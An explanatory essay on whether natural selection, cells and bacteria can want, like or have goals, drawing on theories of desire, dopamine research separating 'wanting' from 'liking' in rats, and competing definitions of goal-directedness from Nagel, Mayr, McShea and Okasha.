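# Can evolution, cells and bacteria want or like anything?

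## What do wanting, liking and having a goal mean?

Biologists, philosophers and ordinary speakers often describe living things, and even evolution, with words used primarily for human psychology. They say that evolution wants offspring, that a cell prefers glucose, or that a bacterium likes sugar. Both the philosophy of biology and the philosophy of mind bear on when such statements are true, but much of the answer depends on which sense of each verb is meant, since each has several.

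A biologist might write that "selection favours larger beaks", that "*E. coli* prefers glucose" or that "the rat wants the food". These sentences are grammatically alike but make different kinds of claim. The first describes a population of birds over generations. It is true if larger beaks give birds higher fitness, meaning expected success in leaving descendants, whatever the birds' states of mind. The second describes what cells do when they have more than one option. In a broth that contains both glucose and lactose, the bacterium *Escherichia coli* typically uses up the glucose first, which a microbiologist can check by measuring the sugars. The third is a claim about the cause of behaviour. Someone who watches a rat run to a food cup sees only the run, but "wants" means that something inside the rat, directed at food, produced it. That claim could be false of a rat that runs purely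 out of habit.

### Function, goal, drive, preference and desire

A function is what a trait is for. Philosophers usually explain it as the effect for which natural selection favoured the trait in the past. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise. A goal is the end state toward which a behaviour or process tends, such as the home stream a salmon swims toward. The two are easy to confuse. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a stag's antlers, which have a function, but it would be odd to credit them with a goal because they are not an activity or a process.

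When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two may differ. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Their movements keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can confirm with artificial lamps, so constant light is the goal. But the light level is mainly a cue. Wright thought the function was to provide a steady supply of oxygen; Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators.

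"Goal-directed" is ambiguous. In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Ernst Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel applied it very widely, to processes that reach an end state from different starting points or despite disturbance. Researchers on animal cognition tend to also require an inner representation of the end state, meaning a state that stands for it, guides behaviour accordingly and can be mistaken. An insect flying toward a light is goal-directed in the older sense, but it is a standard example of behaviour that isn't goal-directed in the newer one. Teleology is explaining something by the end it serves. Biologists use a separate word, "teleonomy", for the apparent purposiveness of organisms, which evolution explains without anyone's foresight. Colin Pittendrigh introduced the term in 1958.

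A drive is a motivating state tied to a bodily need. Hunger, the usual example, can make an animal restless and readier to eat even if the animal does not represent any particular meal.

A preference is a ranking of options, but the word can refer either to a pattern of choices or to an inner state that causes them. Decision theorists can use the pattern alone to assign numerical values to the options. Suppose a person ranks mangoes above peaches and peaches above plums. If a mango has a value of 1 and a plum has a value of 0, the value of a peach is the probability *p* at which the person is indifferent between a certain peach and a gamble that gives a mango with probability *p* and a plum otherwise. This is because the gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which equals *p*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that such numbers exist for anyone whose rankings meet a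 few consistency conditions. The proof doesn't require the chooser to have a mind. When microbiologists report a preference for glucose, they normally mean only a pattern of choices.

A desire is a state of an individual that has an object and helps to cause behaviour aimed at that object. If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), she will also usually find the thought of tea pleasant and keep returning to it, and having some will seem a good idea to her. The object can be quite specific. Eating a vole soon would presumably satisfy an owl's desire for one, but possessing one uneaten or eating one next year would not.

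### Direction of fit

A desire has conditions under which it is satisfied, just as a belief has conditions under which it is true. They differ in what should change when they don't match the world, which philosophers call direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated this with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective should correct the list. If the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should change what is in the basket. A belief is like the detective's list because it should match the world, whereas a desire is like the shopping list because it is satisfied when the world comes to match it.

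Philosophers still disagree about what the comparison literally means. A normative proposal is that beliefs ought to conform to the world, and the world ought to conform to desires. A causal proposal is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, whereas desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. The choice between them matters for simple organisms because it is much easier to imagine a state inside a bacterium that tends to bring about a certain result than to see why the world *ought* to conform to that state.

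### What makes a state a desire?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory of desire identifies it with a disposition to act. In the simple version, to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. This is too broad, because a woman who stutters is disposed to stutter but doesn't want to. Michael Smith and others therefore say that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A cell might well meet the simple definition but not this one, because it lacks beliefs. Dennis Stampe gives a counterexample to the refined version. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault may end up serving that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. This case is also a problem for the causal account of direction of fit, because the belief tends to make itself true.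 Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid Stampe's problem by appealing to biological function. For them, a desire is a state whose function is to produce the actions that satisfy it, and a belief about double faults doesn't have the function of causing them.

On pleasure-based theories, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Galen Strawson argues for this by imagining creatures that cannot act but are glad or sorry about what happens; they would still seem to have desires. The standard objection is that pleasure is normally an effect of satisfying a desire, and an effect cannot be identical with its cause. Peter Carruthers reverses that order in *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book. A person who enjoys finishing a tedious job rarely wants the finishing to continue, so the enjoyment cannot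 consist in a desire for more of the same. For Carruthers, to desire something is to represent doing it or getting it in a way that already includes some pleasure, and pleasure, which need not be conscious, represents adaptive value. On his view, desires can therefore be correct or incorrect, much as beliefs can, and philosophers have assigned them the wrong direction of fit. Apart from an automatic urge to move, which is one component of desire, only the resulting intentions have the shopping list's direction of fit.

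A third family of theories ties desire to goodness. In the oldest version, perhaps that of Socrates, to want something is to believe it is good. David Lewis showed that this leads to inconsistency within a standard form of decision theory, because rational agents revise their beliefs and desires by different rules. Stampe and Graham Oddie propose instead that to desire something is for it to *appear* good, as a face can appear familiar even to someone who knows it is a stranger's. Animals pose a problem for both versions. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that rats represent anything as good. If they can desire without doing so, it is unclear why people should be different. A defender could reply that appearing good requires very little, perhaps only valence, the positive or negative value that a stimulus has for an organism, but the theory would then be hard to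 distinguish from Carruthers's.

Building on work by Fred Dretske, Timothy Schroeder argues that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process by which an animal's tendencies change with the rewards that follow them. He relies largely on neuroscience, arguing that a single brain structure, the reward system that releases the chemical messenger dopamine, is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that people associate with desire. On this view, an organism could desire sunny days without feeling better in the sun or doing anything to reach it, provided that it represented and learned in the right way. Critics find this implausible. Schroeder can reply that everyday ideas about desire do not settle what desire is, just as everyday ideas about water do not settle what water is.

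Some philosophers say that a creature desires something when it has enough of the usual features of desire, rather than defining desire by a single feature. One of these features, which T. M. Scanlon emphasises, is that the desired object keeps drawing the creature's attention.

All of these theories treat desire as a state of mind. In *Lacking, Needing, and Wanting*, David Hunter argues instead that to want something is to lack it and need it, so wanting is not essentially a state of mind. What a thing needs depends on what it takes to be a good thing of its kind. A dry geranium wants water because it needs water to be a healthy geranium, and a rusting gear wants oil. A sharp knife needs sharpness but does not want it, because it is already sharp. Pebbles presumably want nothing as pebbles, since no pebble is a better pebble than another. English speakers once tended to use "want" this way,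 and dictionaries still record houses "in want of repair", though Hunter treats this history as inspiration and not as proof.

An obvious objection to equating wanting with needing is that people want ice cream they do not need, and need exercise they do not want. Hunter answers that needs vary in urgency and can conflict. Everybody needs a little joy, and a person who claims not to want exercise may mean only that she wishes she did not need it. This answer is ingenious, but it uses "need" very broadly, and Hunter admits that he is somewhat drawn to the view that he is describing just one sense of an ambiguous word. His account also creates a problem for biology. Hunter holds that when a sunflower turns to the light, it exercises a power, and doing so happens to satisfy a want. The want is not the power, and it need not cause the movement. A biologist who explains a rat's run by saying that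 the rat wants food is trying to name what caused the run, but a want in Hunter's sense may not have caused it.

### When wanting and liking come apart

In everyday speech people mostly want what they like, and for a long time reward researchers relied on that. If a rat chose a food, ate a lot of it or pressed a lever for it, they inferred that the food gave it pleasure. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argued that such tests measure only one of two separable processes, which they call "wanting" and "liking" in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998). "Wanting" sets off goal-directed behaviour and makes a stimulus attractive, while "liking" is the evaluation that normally produces conscious pleasure. They use quotation marks because they think both processes can occur without conscious feeling.

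The taste reactivity test measures liking separately from wanting because the animal does not have to seek anything. An experimenter runs a small amount of liquid into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, films the face and paws, and counts the reactions in slow motion. Rats given sugar lick their paws and make rhythmic and sideways tongue movements, while rats given bitter quinine gape, rub their chins and flail their forelimbs. Human babies react to sweet and bitter in related ways on the day of birth.

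The prevailing theory at the time was that dopamine produces pleasure. Rats that lose most of their dopamine stop eating and drinking and will starve beside their food unless someone feeds them, as if they no longer enjoyed anything. An earlier experiment by Berridge's group, *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), had found essentially normal taste reactions in such rats. But those rats had kept about 15% of the dopamine in the main region measured, and possibly more elsewhere, which might still have been enough to produce pleasure.

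For the 1998 study, the researchers injected 28 rats with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons, and gave ten control rats the same injection without the toxin. They kept the treated rats alive with liquid food through a stomach tube. Two died, and the researchers excluded four that soon began to eat again. The analysis covers the twelve of the remaining 22 that ate nothing on their own throughout the first series of tests, which ended 17 days after surgery. On average, these twelve had lost 90% of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74% in the nucleus accumbens, two forebrain regions central to reward. Eight had lost over 98% in the neostriatum, and three of these had lost over 99% in both regions.

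The twelve rats reacted to sugar as often as the controls and, like them, reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one. The eight with the heaviest losses in the neostriatum showed more pleasure reactions than the controls, with scores of about 5.9 against 3.3. Reactions to quinine were also normal.

Berridge and Robinson considered whether these reactions were only brainstem reflexes, since rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain also react to sweet and bitter tastes. Those rats cannot learn to react differently to a taste that has made them ill, so the researchers tested whether the treated rats could. They gave eight of the treated rats and seven controls a new sweet drink, followed each time by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After three pairings, both groups had shifted from pleasure reactions toward disgust. In a third experiment, with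 seven treated rats and five controls, the sedative diazepam, which makes food more palatable to normal rats, increased both groups' pleasure reactions to sugar.

This evidence is limited because only three rats had lost nearly all their dopamine in both regions. One of them gave as many pleasure reactions to the sweet drink after the lithium as before, though its disgust reactions rose too, and the near-tripling of the three rats' reactions under diazepam was not statistically significant. With groups this small, failing to find a difference is also weak evidence that none exists. The result is still persuasive because three quite different tests agreed, and because another experiment found the opposite dissociation. When Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats, the animals ate avidly, but their pleasure reactions to tastes did not increase,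 and their disgust reactions, if anything, rose.

Later evidence from people points in the same direction. Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine, but in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) cite patients with the disease who gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings of liking, even when they were apathetic about such rewards. They also describe cocaine users who insisted that two buttons both delivered a placebo but kept choosing the one that delivered a very low dose of the drug. They write that most neuroscientists who study emotion no longer think dopamine causes pleasure.

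Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine affects wanting but not liking. Rats lick in bursts, and many researchers treat the length of a burst as a sign of how good the liquid tastes. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*, a 2024 review, notes that drugs which block one class of dopamine receptor shorten the bursts, much as diluting the sugar does, which suggests that the drugs reduce liking. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) argues that licking, unlike taste reactivity, mixes wanting with liking, because a rat has to approach the spout and drink of its own accord. That is a reasonable objection, but it leaves the case that dopamine does not affect liking heavily dependent on taste reactivity. Other researchers accept that dopamine is not pleasure but doubt that it is wanting either.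 *Putting desire on a budget* (2012) draws on John Salamone's finding that changes in dopamine don't affect a rat's food preferences when food is freely available, and alter its choices only when the better food takes effort to get.

Work from 2026 mostly supports the split between wanting and liking, but also shows how closely the two processes sit together in the brain. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, Murata and Berridge (2026) injected three drugs into one small region of the rat forebrain, and each increased pleasure reactions to sugar. None did so in a neighbouring region, where one of the drugs increased disgust. The known pleasure-boosting spots lie inside larger circuits that also generate wanting. In *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026) asked 52 patients with depression and 51 healthy volunteers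 to rate snacks first from pictures and then with the food in front of them. At the picture stage, the patients expected to like the snacks as much as the volunteers did but wanted them about five points less on a 100-point scale, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Once the food was within reach, the difference in wanting disappeared. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, a brain-imaging study, likewise found that the nucleus accumbens responded most clearly to the prospect of food and a region of the prefrontal cortex to the arrival of juice, but participants did not rate how much they enjoyed the juice.

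Theories of desire differ on whether a rat without dopamine, which ignores food but licks its paws when sugar reaches its tongue, desires sugar. It apparently does not if desire is a disposition to act, but apparently does if desire is a disposition to take pleasure, at least if the reactions are a sign of pleasure. In that case, the rat is a rough real-life counterpart of Strawson's imaginary creatures. Carolyn Morillo defended a pleasure-based theory partly by identifying pleasure with the release of dopamine, and the same rats are evidence against that identification.

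### Three ways to take a statement about wanting

Even after settling on a sense of "want", a speaker can mean the whole sentence in different ways. Okasha distinguishes three ways to mean statements about goals in biology, and they also apply to statements about wanting and liking.

Such a statement may be literally true. Okasha argues that if inner representations cause much of what people do, then shared ancestry and similar nervous systems give us good reason to expect the same of some other animals. On this view, we have no reason to dismiss every such description as anthropomorphic.

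It may instead be a projection of human psychology onto something that lacks it. Experiments suggest that people see purpose where there is none from an early age, and scientists may do so too. *Portia* spiders make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they appear to study the ground before they set out. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule, choosing its direction at each moment by whether horizontal lines are in view. Saying that the spider plans its route would be false and would discourage people from looking for the rule.

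The statement may instead be useful shorthand. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may explain that they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. Okasha thinks this summarises why the behaviour evolved, and that the bees have no such want. The shorthand is harmless as long as the biologist can give the full evolutionary explanation and does not mistake the shorthand for a description of what goes on inside the bee.

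The same sentence can be literally true, a projection or shorthand, depending on what the speaker means. "The geranium wants water" is literally true in Hunter's sense of "want". A visitor who says it while imagining that the plant is suffering from thirst is probably projecting, and a gardener who means that the leaves will droop by evening without water is using shorthand.

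## Is steady movement toward an end state enough for a goal?

In the mid-twentieth century, several scientists and philosophers tried to define a goal without mentioning minds. If they had succeeded, a biologist could say that a salmon's goal is its home stream and be describing only how the fish behaves, not what it thinks or feels. These writers mostly agreed that migrating birds and homing torpedoes have goals and that marbles and pendulums don't, but it turned out to be very hard to find a definition that fit all these cases.

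### Negative feedback

The best-known early attempt to explain goals as movement toward an end state came from work during the Second World War, when Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a target.

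In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used this idea to classify behaviour, relying only on what an observer can detect from outside. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at some final condition. They admit that this definition is vague, but it does exclude a clock, because the hands aren't moving toward any final condition, even though people make clocks for a purpose. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. A snake's strike at a frog is over too quickly for the snake to correct it, so they class it as purposeful but not teleological.

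A thermostat is a simple case of negative feedback. Suppose it is set to 20 °C, the room is at 17 °C, and it runs a heater and a cooler to halve the remaining error every ten minutes. The error starts at 3 degrees, so the room warms by 1.5 degrees to 18.5 °C, then to 19.25 °C, then to about 19.6 °C. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 16 °C, the error is 4 degrees and the next correction is 2 degrees. In general, if the device corrects an error *e* by *k* times *e* at each step, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. Here *k* is 0.5. If *k* were 2.5, an error of 3 would become −4.5, then 6.75, then about −10.1, and the room would swing from 17 °C to 24.5 °C, down to 13.25 °C and up to about 30 °C.

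Rosenblueth and his co-authors noticed a very similar pattern in people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Their account therefore did more than redefine a word, since it led them to a hypothesis about the brain.

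The same equation also fits things that nobody thinks have goals. A marble in a bowl of thick syrup, 3 cm from the lowest point, creeps back toward it, covering roughly half of the remaining distance in each equal stretch of time. If someone nudges it away, it starts again. An observer who saw only the numbers could not tell whether they came from the marble or the thermostat.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude both the marble and a river running to the sea because both move passively. But the source of the energy seems to be the wrong test. The same paper also classes a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the air supplies the energy, which would mean that a vulture gliding down to a carcass has no purpose until it flaps its wings.

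Francis Heylighen recently proposed defining goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor, a state or set of states to which a system returns after a disturbance. He excludes the marble by considering only systems that are far from equilibrium. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) points out that this restriction also excludes Lenia, a family of computer simulations that meets many of the usual criteria for goal-directedness but has no obvious quantity corresponding to energy.

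Another problem is that a goal may not exist. The 1943 paper describes feedback partly in terms of "signals from the goal", which suits a torpedo that steers by the noise of its target ship. But a tadpole cannot receive signals from the frog it has yet to become, and a salmon cannot receive them from a home stream that has dried up. The paper also describes feedback as control by the difference between an object's present state and its final state, which doesn't require a signal from the goal. This description fits the thermostat, which has a dial to set the final temperature, but it leaves open what, if anything, corresponds to the dial in a salmon or a tadpole.

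### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, who published his main work on the subject in 1950, also looked for goals in behaviour. According to *A Sharper Image* (2020), he saw goal-directedness as an objective property of a system that an observer can discover by watching it over time, without assuming hidden mental states. Ernest Nagel developed the idea and named two signs of goal-directed behaviour. It is plastic, meaning it can reach the end state from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent, meaning it corrects for disturbances.

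Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. If a person drinks a lot, the kidneys remove more water, and if the person sweats heavily, the muscles release water into the blood. A thermostat also passes both tests, and so does a tadpole, because its development corrects many of its own errors.

But the marble and the river pass this test too. The marble reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side, and it returns there after a nudge. The river can start from any of many springs, and if a landslide blocks its path, the water rises until it spills over and flows on. It is also hard to infer a goal from a river's behaviour, because most rivers behave as though they were heading both for the sea and for lower ground. Nobody would say that the Jordan has failed to reach the ocean because it ends in the Dead Sea.

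Nagel therefore added a condition of independence. A marble's position determines the force that pushes it back, but no law of physics connects how much a person has drunk with how hard the kidneys work. *Goal-directed systems and the good* shows that this contrast, though intuitive, is very difficult to state. Bedau tests several versions, mostly on pendulums, which return to rest much as marbles do.

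Requiring at least two independent variables to govern the system doesn't exclude all pendulums. A pendulum hanging from a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the length of the band and gravity does not. If the system must instead have two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, but adding a magnet surely doesn't give a pendulum a goal. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the blood system, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the blood and not to each other. We also can't simply require the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring forces, because when a system pursues a goal successfully, its restoring forces match the disturbances.

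In his final version, Nagel required the balance between these forces to come from the way the system is put together, not just from the laws of nature. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed, whatever the position of the weights. Bedau replies that the marble also meets this requirement. If someone smashes the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the bottom, so this balance also depended on how someone put the system together.

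A defender of Nagel could answer that the governor has a part that responds to the engine's speed and adjusts it, whereas nothing in the bowl keeps track of the marble. That does seem to be the relevant difference. But a defender who gives this answer is treating the mechanism as more important than the pattern of behaviour, and is close to saying that one part of the system carries information about another. Bedau instead thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to define goals without reference to value.

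### An evolved program

Ernst Mayr thought salmon differ from marbles because salmon have an evolved program, by which he mainly meant instructions in DNA. On his account, such a program guides a goal-directed process to an endpoint, where the process stops. A rock that falls down a well also reaches an endpoint, but only because of the laws of nature. Mayr called such processes "teleomatic", and the movements of marbles and rivers belong in this category. He thought negative feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise but isn't what makes it goal-directed.

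This account has two advantages. The program exists before the process begins, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. A salmon can also have a goal it will never reach, because it still has the program even if its home stream is gone. Mayr also allowed for learning by distinguishing closed programs, which contain fixed instructions, from open ones, which experience can modify. A salmon needs an open program because it learns the smell of its home stream when it is young.

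Nagel objected that some programmed processes have no goal, such as the knee reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the tap stretches the thigh muscle, and a circuit through the spinal cord makes the muscle contract, so the leg kicks. But this counterexample is not clear-cut, because the same circuit also helps people stand by resisting small, unexpected stretches of the muscle. This is negative feedback with a steady muscle length as its end state, so one could reasonably say that the circuit has a goal even though the kick achieves nothing.

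Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program. People judge that a salmon is heading for its stream by watching it, so he thought the definition of a goal-directed process should refer to behaviour they can observe. Okasha answers that Nagel confused how people recognise a goal-directed process with what makes it one. People recognised gold by its colour and weight for thousands of years before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but its atomic number is what makes it gold.

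Genetics raises a more damaging problem for Mayr. Okasha notes that whether a cell uses a gene often depends on the cell's surroundings, so the genome is not a fixed set of instructions that starts a process and then controls it. A tadpole's growth and a salmon's migration require genes, but they also require many other things. Okasha concludes that "program" is at best a metaphor.

The table applies the three accounts to the same six cases. The column on persistence and plasticity leaves out Nagel's extra condition because it is unclear which version would work.

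| Case | Negative feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble settling in a bowl | No, because gravity does the work | Yes | No |
| River running to the sea | No, because gravity does the work | Yes, but the end state could be the sea or lower ground | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only if a human design counts as a program |
| Knee reflex | Not for the kick; arguably for the circuit | Not for the kick; arguably for the circuit | Yes |
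| Tadpole becoming a frog | Unclear what plays the part of the dial | Yes | Yes |
| Salmon whose stream has dried up | No signals come from the stream | Doubtful, because the fish cannot reach the end state | Yes |

A salmon whose stream has dried up is a problem for any definition of a goal based on behaviour. A defender can say that the salmon would reach the stream if it still existed. But the salmon would do many other things in other circumstances, and the defender has to explain why this one reveals its goal. The natural explanation is that the fish is looking for the stream. This explanation refers to something inside the fish.

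### Wanting as the core case

Woodfield (1976) argued that the core idea of a goal is the idea of wanting to achieve something, and that people extend it to any process that arises from an inner state sufficiently like a want. This makes it easy to understand how a goal can involve something that doesn't exist. An explorer can want to find a city that never existed, and a state inside a salmon can likewise be directed at a stream that is no longer there.

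Nagel replied that a tadpole's development is obviously directed at becoming a frog. But the inner state responsible is presumably some complicated arrangement of genetic material, and he saw no useful sense in which that resembles a desire or a belief. Okasha agrees that growing into a frog is not much like deliberately pursuing a goal.

This objection refutes Woodfield only if tadpoles really have the goal of becoming frogs. Woodfield could have denied that they do and said that biologists who attribute this goal to them are speaking loosely. Okasha thinks that a view of this sort, on which talk of goals in biology is partly anthropomorphic, may still be defensible. But if Woodfield was right, we have to understand wanting before we can know what counts as a goal, which is awkward for anyone who hoped to explain wants in terms of goals.

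### A small thing inside a large field

The biologist Daniel McShea instead explains goal-directedness by something outside the organism. In *Machine wanting* (2013), he proposes that every goal-directed system consists of a smaller entity moving within a larger field that contains and directs it. The entity must also move somewhat independently of the field, or it could never stray from its course and there would be nothing to correct.

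The field accounts for both of Nagel's signs, plasticity and persistence. A torpedo that homes in on the sound of a ship is plastic because it can start from anywhere within earshot. It is persistent because, if a current pushes it aside, it is still surrounded by the sound and can turn back. The torpedo needs its internal machinery, but that machinery contains no information about where the ship is. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) compares an old mechanical watch with one that gets the time from a phone. Both have intricate mechanisms, but only the second corrects itself when it runs slow, because it receives a signal from outside. The paper also describes dung beetles that keep to a straight line by using the light of the Milky Way.

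Embryos seem to be a counterexample to the idea that goal-directed things are guided from outside, since a tadpole does not follow any beacon. McShea and Babcock answer that "outside" depends on what one is trying to explain. Cells in an embryo release substances that form chemical gradients across large parts of it, and these gradients guide what each cell does. The gradients are inside the embryo but outside the cells. McShea and Babcock note in *Elusive but everywhere* that if an experimenter splits a mouse embryo in half early enough, it will grow into two complete mice. It's hard to see how a cell could contribute to that without information about its surroundings. In *An externalist teleology*, Babcock and McShea (2021) present all this as a correction to Aristotle, who thought that a natural thing has its source of change within itself, whereas something external directs the making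 of a bed or a coat. They think the model of external direction fits both natural things and made ones.

One objection to explaining goal-directedness by fields is that gravity is also a field. McShea and Babcock accept that a ball in a bowl and a hurricane over a warm ocean are goal-directed, and that even a falling rock is, to a negligible degree. They think goal-directedness comes in degrees and that there should be no sharp division between biology and physics.

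Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, gives an argument for counting the ball as goal-directed. He suggests that people deny it has a goal because Newton made its motion unmysterious. Nagel conceded that before Newton a pendulum might well have counted as goal-directed. If biologists discovered a law that predicted a food-seeking microbe's movements almost perfectly, the microbe would seem more like a falling rock. But its behaviour would be no different, so Babcock thinks it would be just as goal-directed as before.

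He is right that a good explanation of a thing's behavior shouldn't rule out its having a goal, but Bedau gives another reason to exclude the ball. If a system's goal is whatever state it settles into, we would assign the wrong goal to a faulty system. A thermostat that sticks and holds the room at 30 °C would count as successfully pursuing 30 °C, when most people would say it was failing to reach 20 °C.

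It is also unclear how to measure degrees of goal-directedness. Babcock's rule of thumb is that a thing is more goal-directed the more it can stray from its path and return. McShea and Babcock count how many levels of fields and entities are nested inside one another, and how many such systems run side by side. These measures can give different answers. A marble in a deep bowl recovers from harder knocks than a marble in a shallow dish, but both have the same number of levels. Being moved by something larger that contains it isn't enough to make a thing goal-directed either. McShea says on his web page *Teleology* that a helium atom in a balloon is not goal-directed, even though moving the balloon moves the atom, on average, by the same amount. He says there must be a delicate balance between direction and freedom, but not where that balance lies.

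A more serious difficulty is that the same field can go with opposite goals. A lamp attracts a moth and drives a cockroach away. Both insects can use the light to locate the lamp, but whether they approach it depends on the insect. McShea and Babcock accept that internal mechanisms carry out the response, but here the mechanism also determines which end state the insect is heading for. Their theory therefore explains how things find their targets much better than why they have those targets.

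The theory could be correct without marbles wanting anything. McShea and Babcock use "wanting" for brain states that push an animal toward thought or action, and they leave open whether anything without neurons has such states. They speculate that a want is itself a field, a large pattern of neural activity that contains and directs the smaller circuits for thinking and moving. They admit there is little positive neuroscientific evidence for this.

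### One kind of process or many?

All of these accounts, except perhaps Woodfield's, assume that goal-directedness is a single thing to define, but Okasha doubts it. Biologists use the word "function" constantly but rarely use "goal-directed" outside neuroscience and psychology, which is surprising if the term names an important feature of the living world. The supposedly goal-directed processes are also very different. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg doesn't help explain how a salmon finds its stream, and neither helps explain how a tadpole becomes a frog.

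Human action fits particularly badly with definitions based on behaviour. People often pursue something briefly and then lose interest, or give up after one failure. Their behaviour is neither persistent nor plastic, but nobody concludes that they had no goal. Okasha infers that human action is on the list because it is caused by a mental representation of the goal. The other items, such as the tadpole, may be there only because they remind people of human action, in which case calling them "goal-directed" reflects the observer's associations as much as the items themselves.

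Some biologists would not be troubled by this. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, defend a very broad use of "goal-directed" on the grounds that it leads to testable claims and the discovery of new capabilities. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* is more cautious. It allows the term as shorthand or as a source of hypotheses for systems that physics and chemistry could in principle explain completely, and warns against crediting a part with a goal that belongs only to the whole. Such usefulness is a good reason to keep using a term, but it does not show that the things the term covers have anything in common. Others, such as Barandiaran and Rama in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for the common feature in the way organisms maintain themselves.

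Okasha suggests that goal-directed processes may share an inner representation of the end state, which helps to cause the process. The representation need not be conscious. The system could, for example, compare the represented state with its actual state and then change its actual state. This resembles the thermostat, whose dial represents 20 °C even if the room never reaches that temperature. The suggestion also fits the salmon, which can remember the smell of a stream that has dried up. The marble and the river have no such representation.

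The tadpole is again the hard case, because including it would mean saying that something in its genome represents a frog. Some philosophers have argued that genes represent the traits they help to produce, but this is much more controversial than saying that a brain represents a place. The Watt governor is also awkward, because it has no dial and no part of it obviously stands for the right speed. The weights, the arms and the valve determine the speed at which the engine settles. Yet Nagel treated both the tadpole and the governor as clear examples of goal-directedness.

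Okasha says that if inner representations pick out the wrong set of processes, we should conclude that goal-directed processes are not a natural kind. This may be hasty, because the traditional list of such processes is only a collection of intuitions. If salmon and people share a mechanism that tadpoles and governors lack, biologists might reasonably reserve the word "goal" for that mechanism and describe a tadpole's growth in some other way.

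## Does natural selection want anything?

If a goal requires an inner representation of the end state, that representation has to be somewhere. In a salmon, it is presumably in the brain. If someone says that evolution wants offspring, it is less obvious where the representation would be, because evolution is a process that happens to populations over many generations, not an organism. Natural selection is the part of that process that people most often describe as choosing.

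### Selection without a selector

Selection requires only that organisms differ, that they pass on some of their differences, and that some of these affect how many descendants they leave. *Teleonomy*, a paper on the history of that word, notes that such a process can produce the appearance of design without a designer.

Suppose half the birds on an island have large beaks and half have small ones, and young birds have the same kind of beak as their parents. The seeds there are hard to crack, so large-beaked birds leave an average of 1.2 surviving young each and small-beaked birds leave 0.8. A type's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its fitness, divided by the mean fitness of the population. The mean here is 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 1, so the share of large-beaked birds rises from 50% to 60%, and then to 69% a generation later.

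If the biologist says that selection "favoured" large beaks, "favoured" refers to the difference between 1.2 and 0.8, plus the claim that the beaks caused it. "Chose" refers to the change from 50% to 60%. Some birds cracked more seeds than others, but nothing compared the two types and picked one. *Off-line synthesis of evolutionarily stable normative systems* points out that the same formula can describe imitation, in which agents copy strategies that have worked well for others. If those agents are people, they are choosing. The formula fits both cases, so it can't show whether anyone chose.

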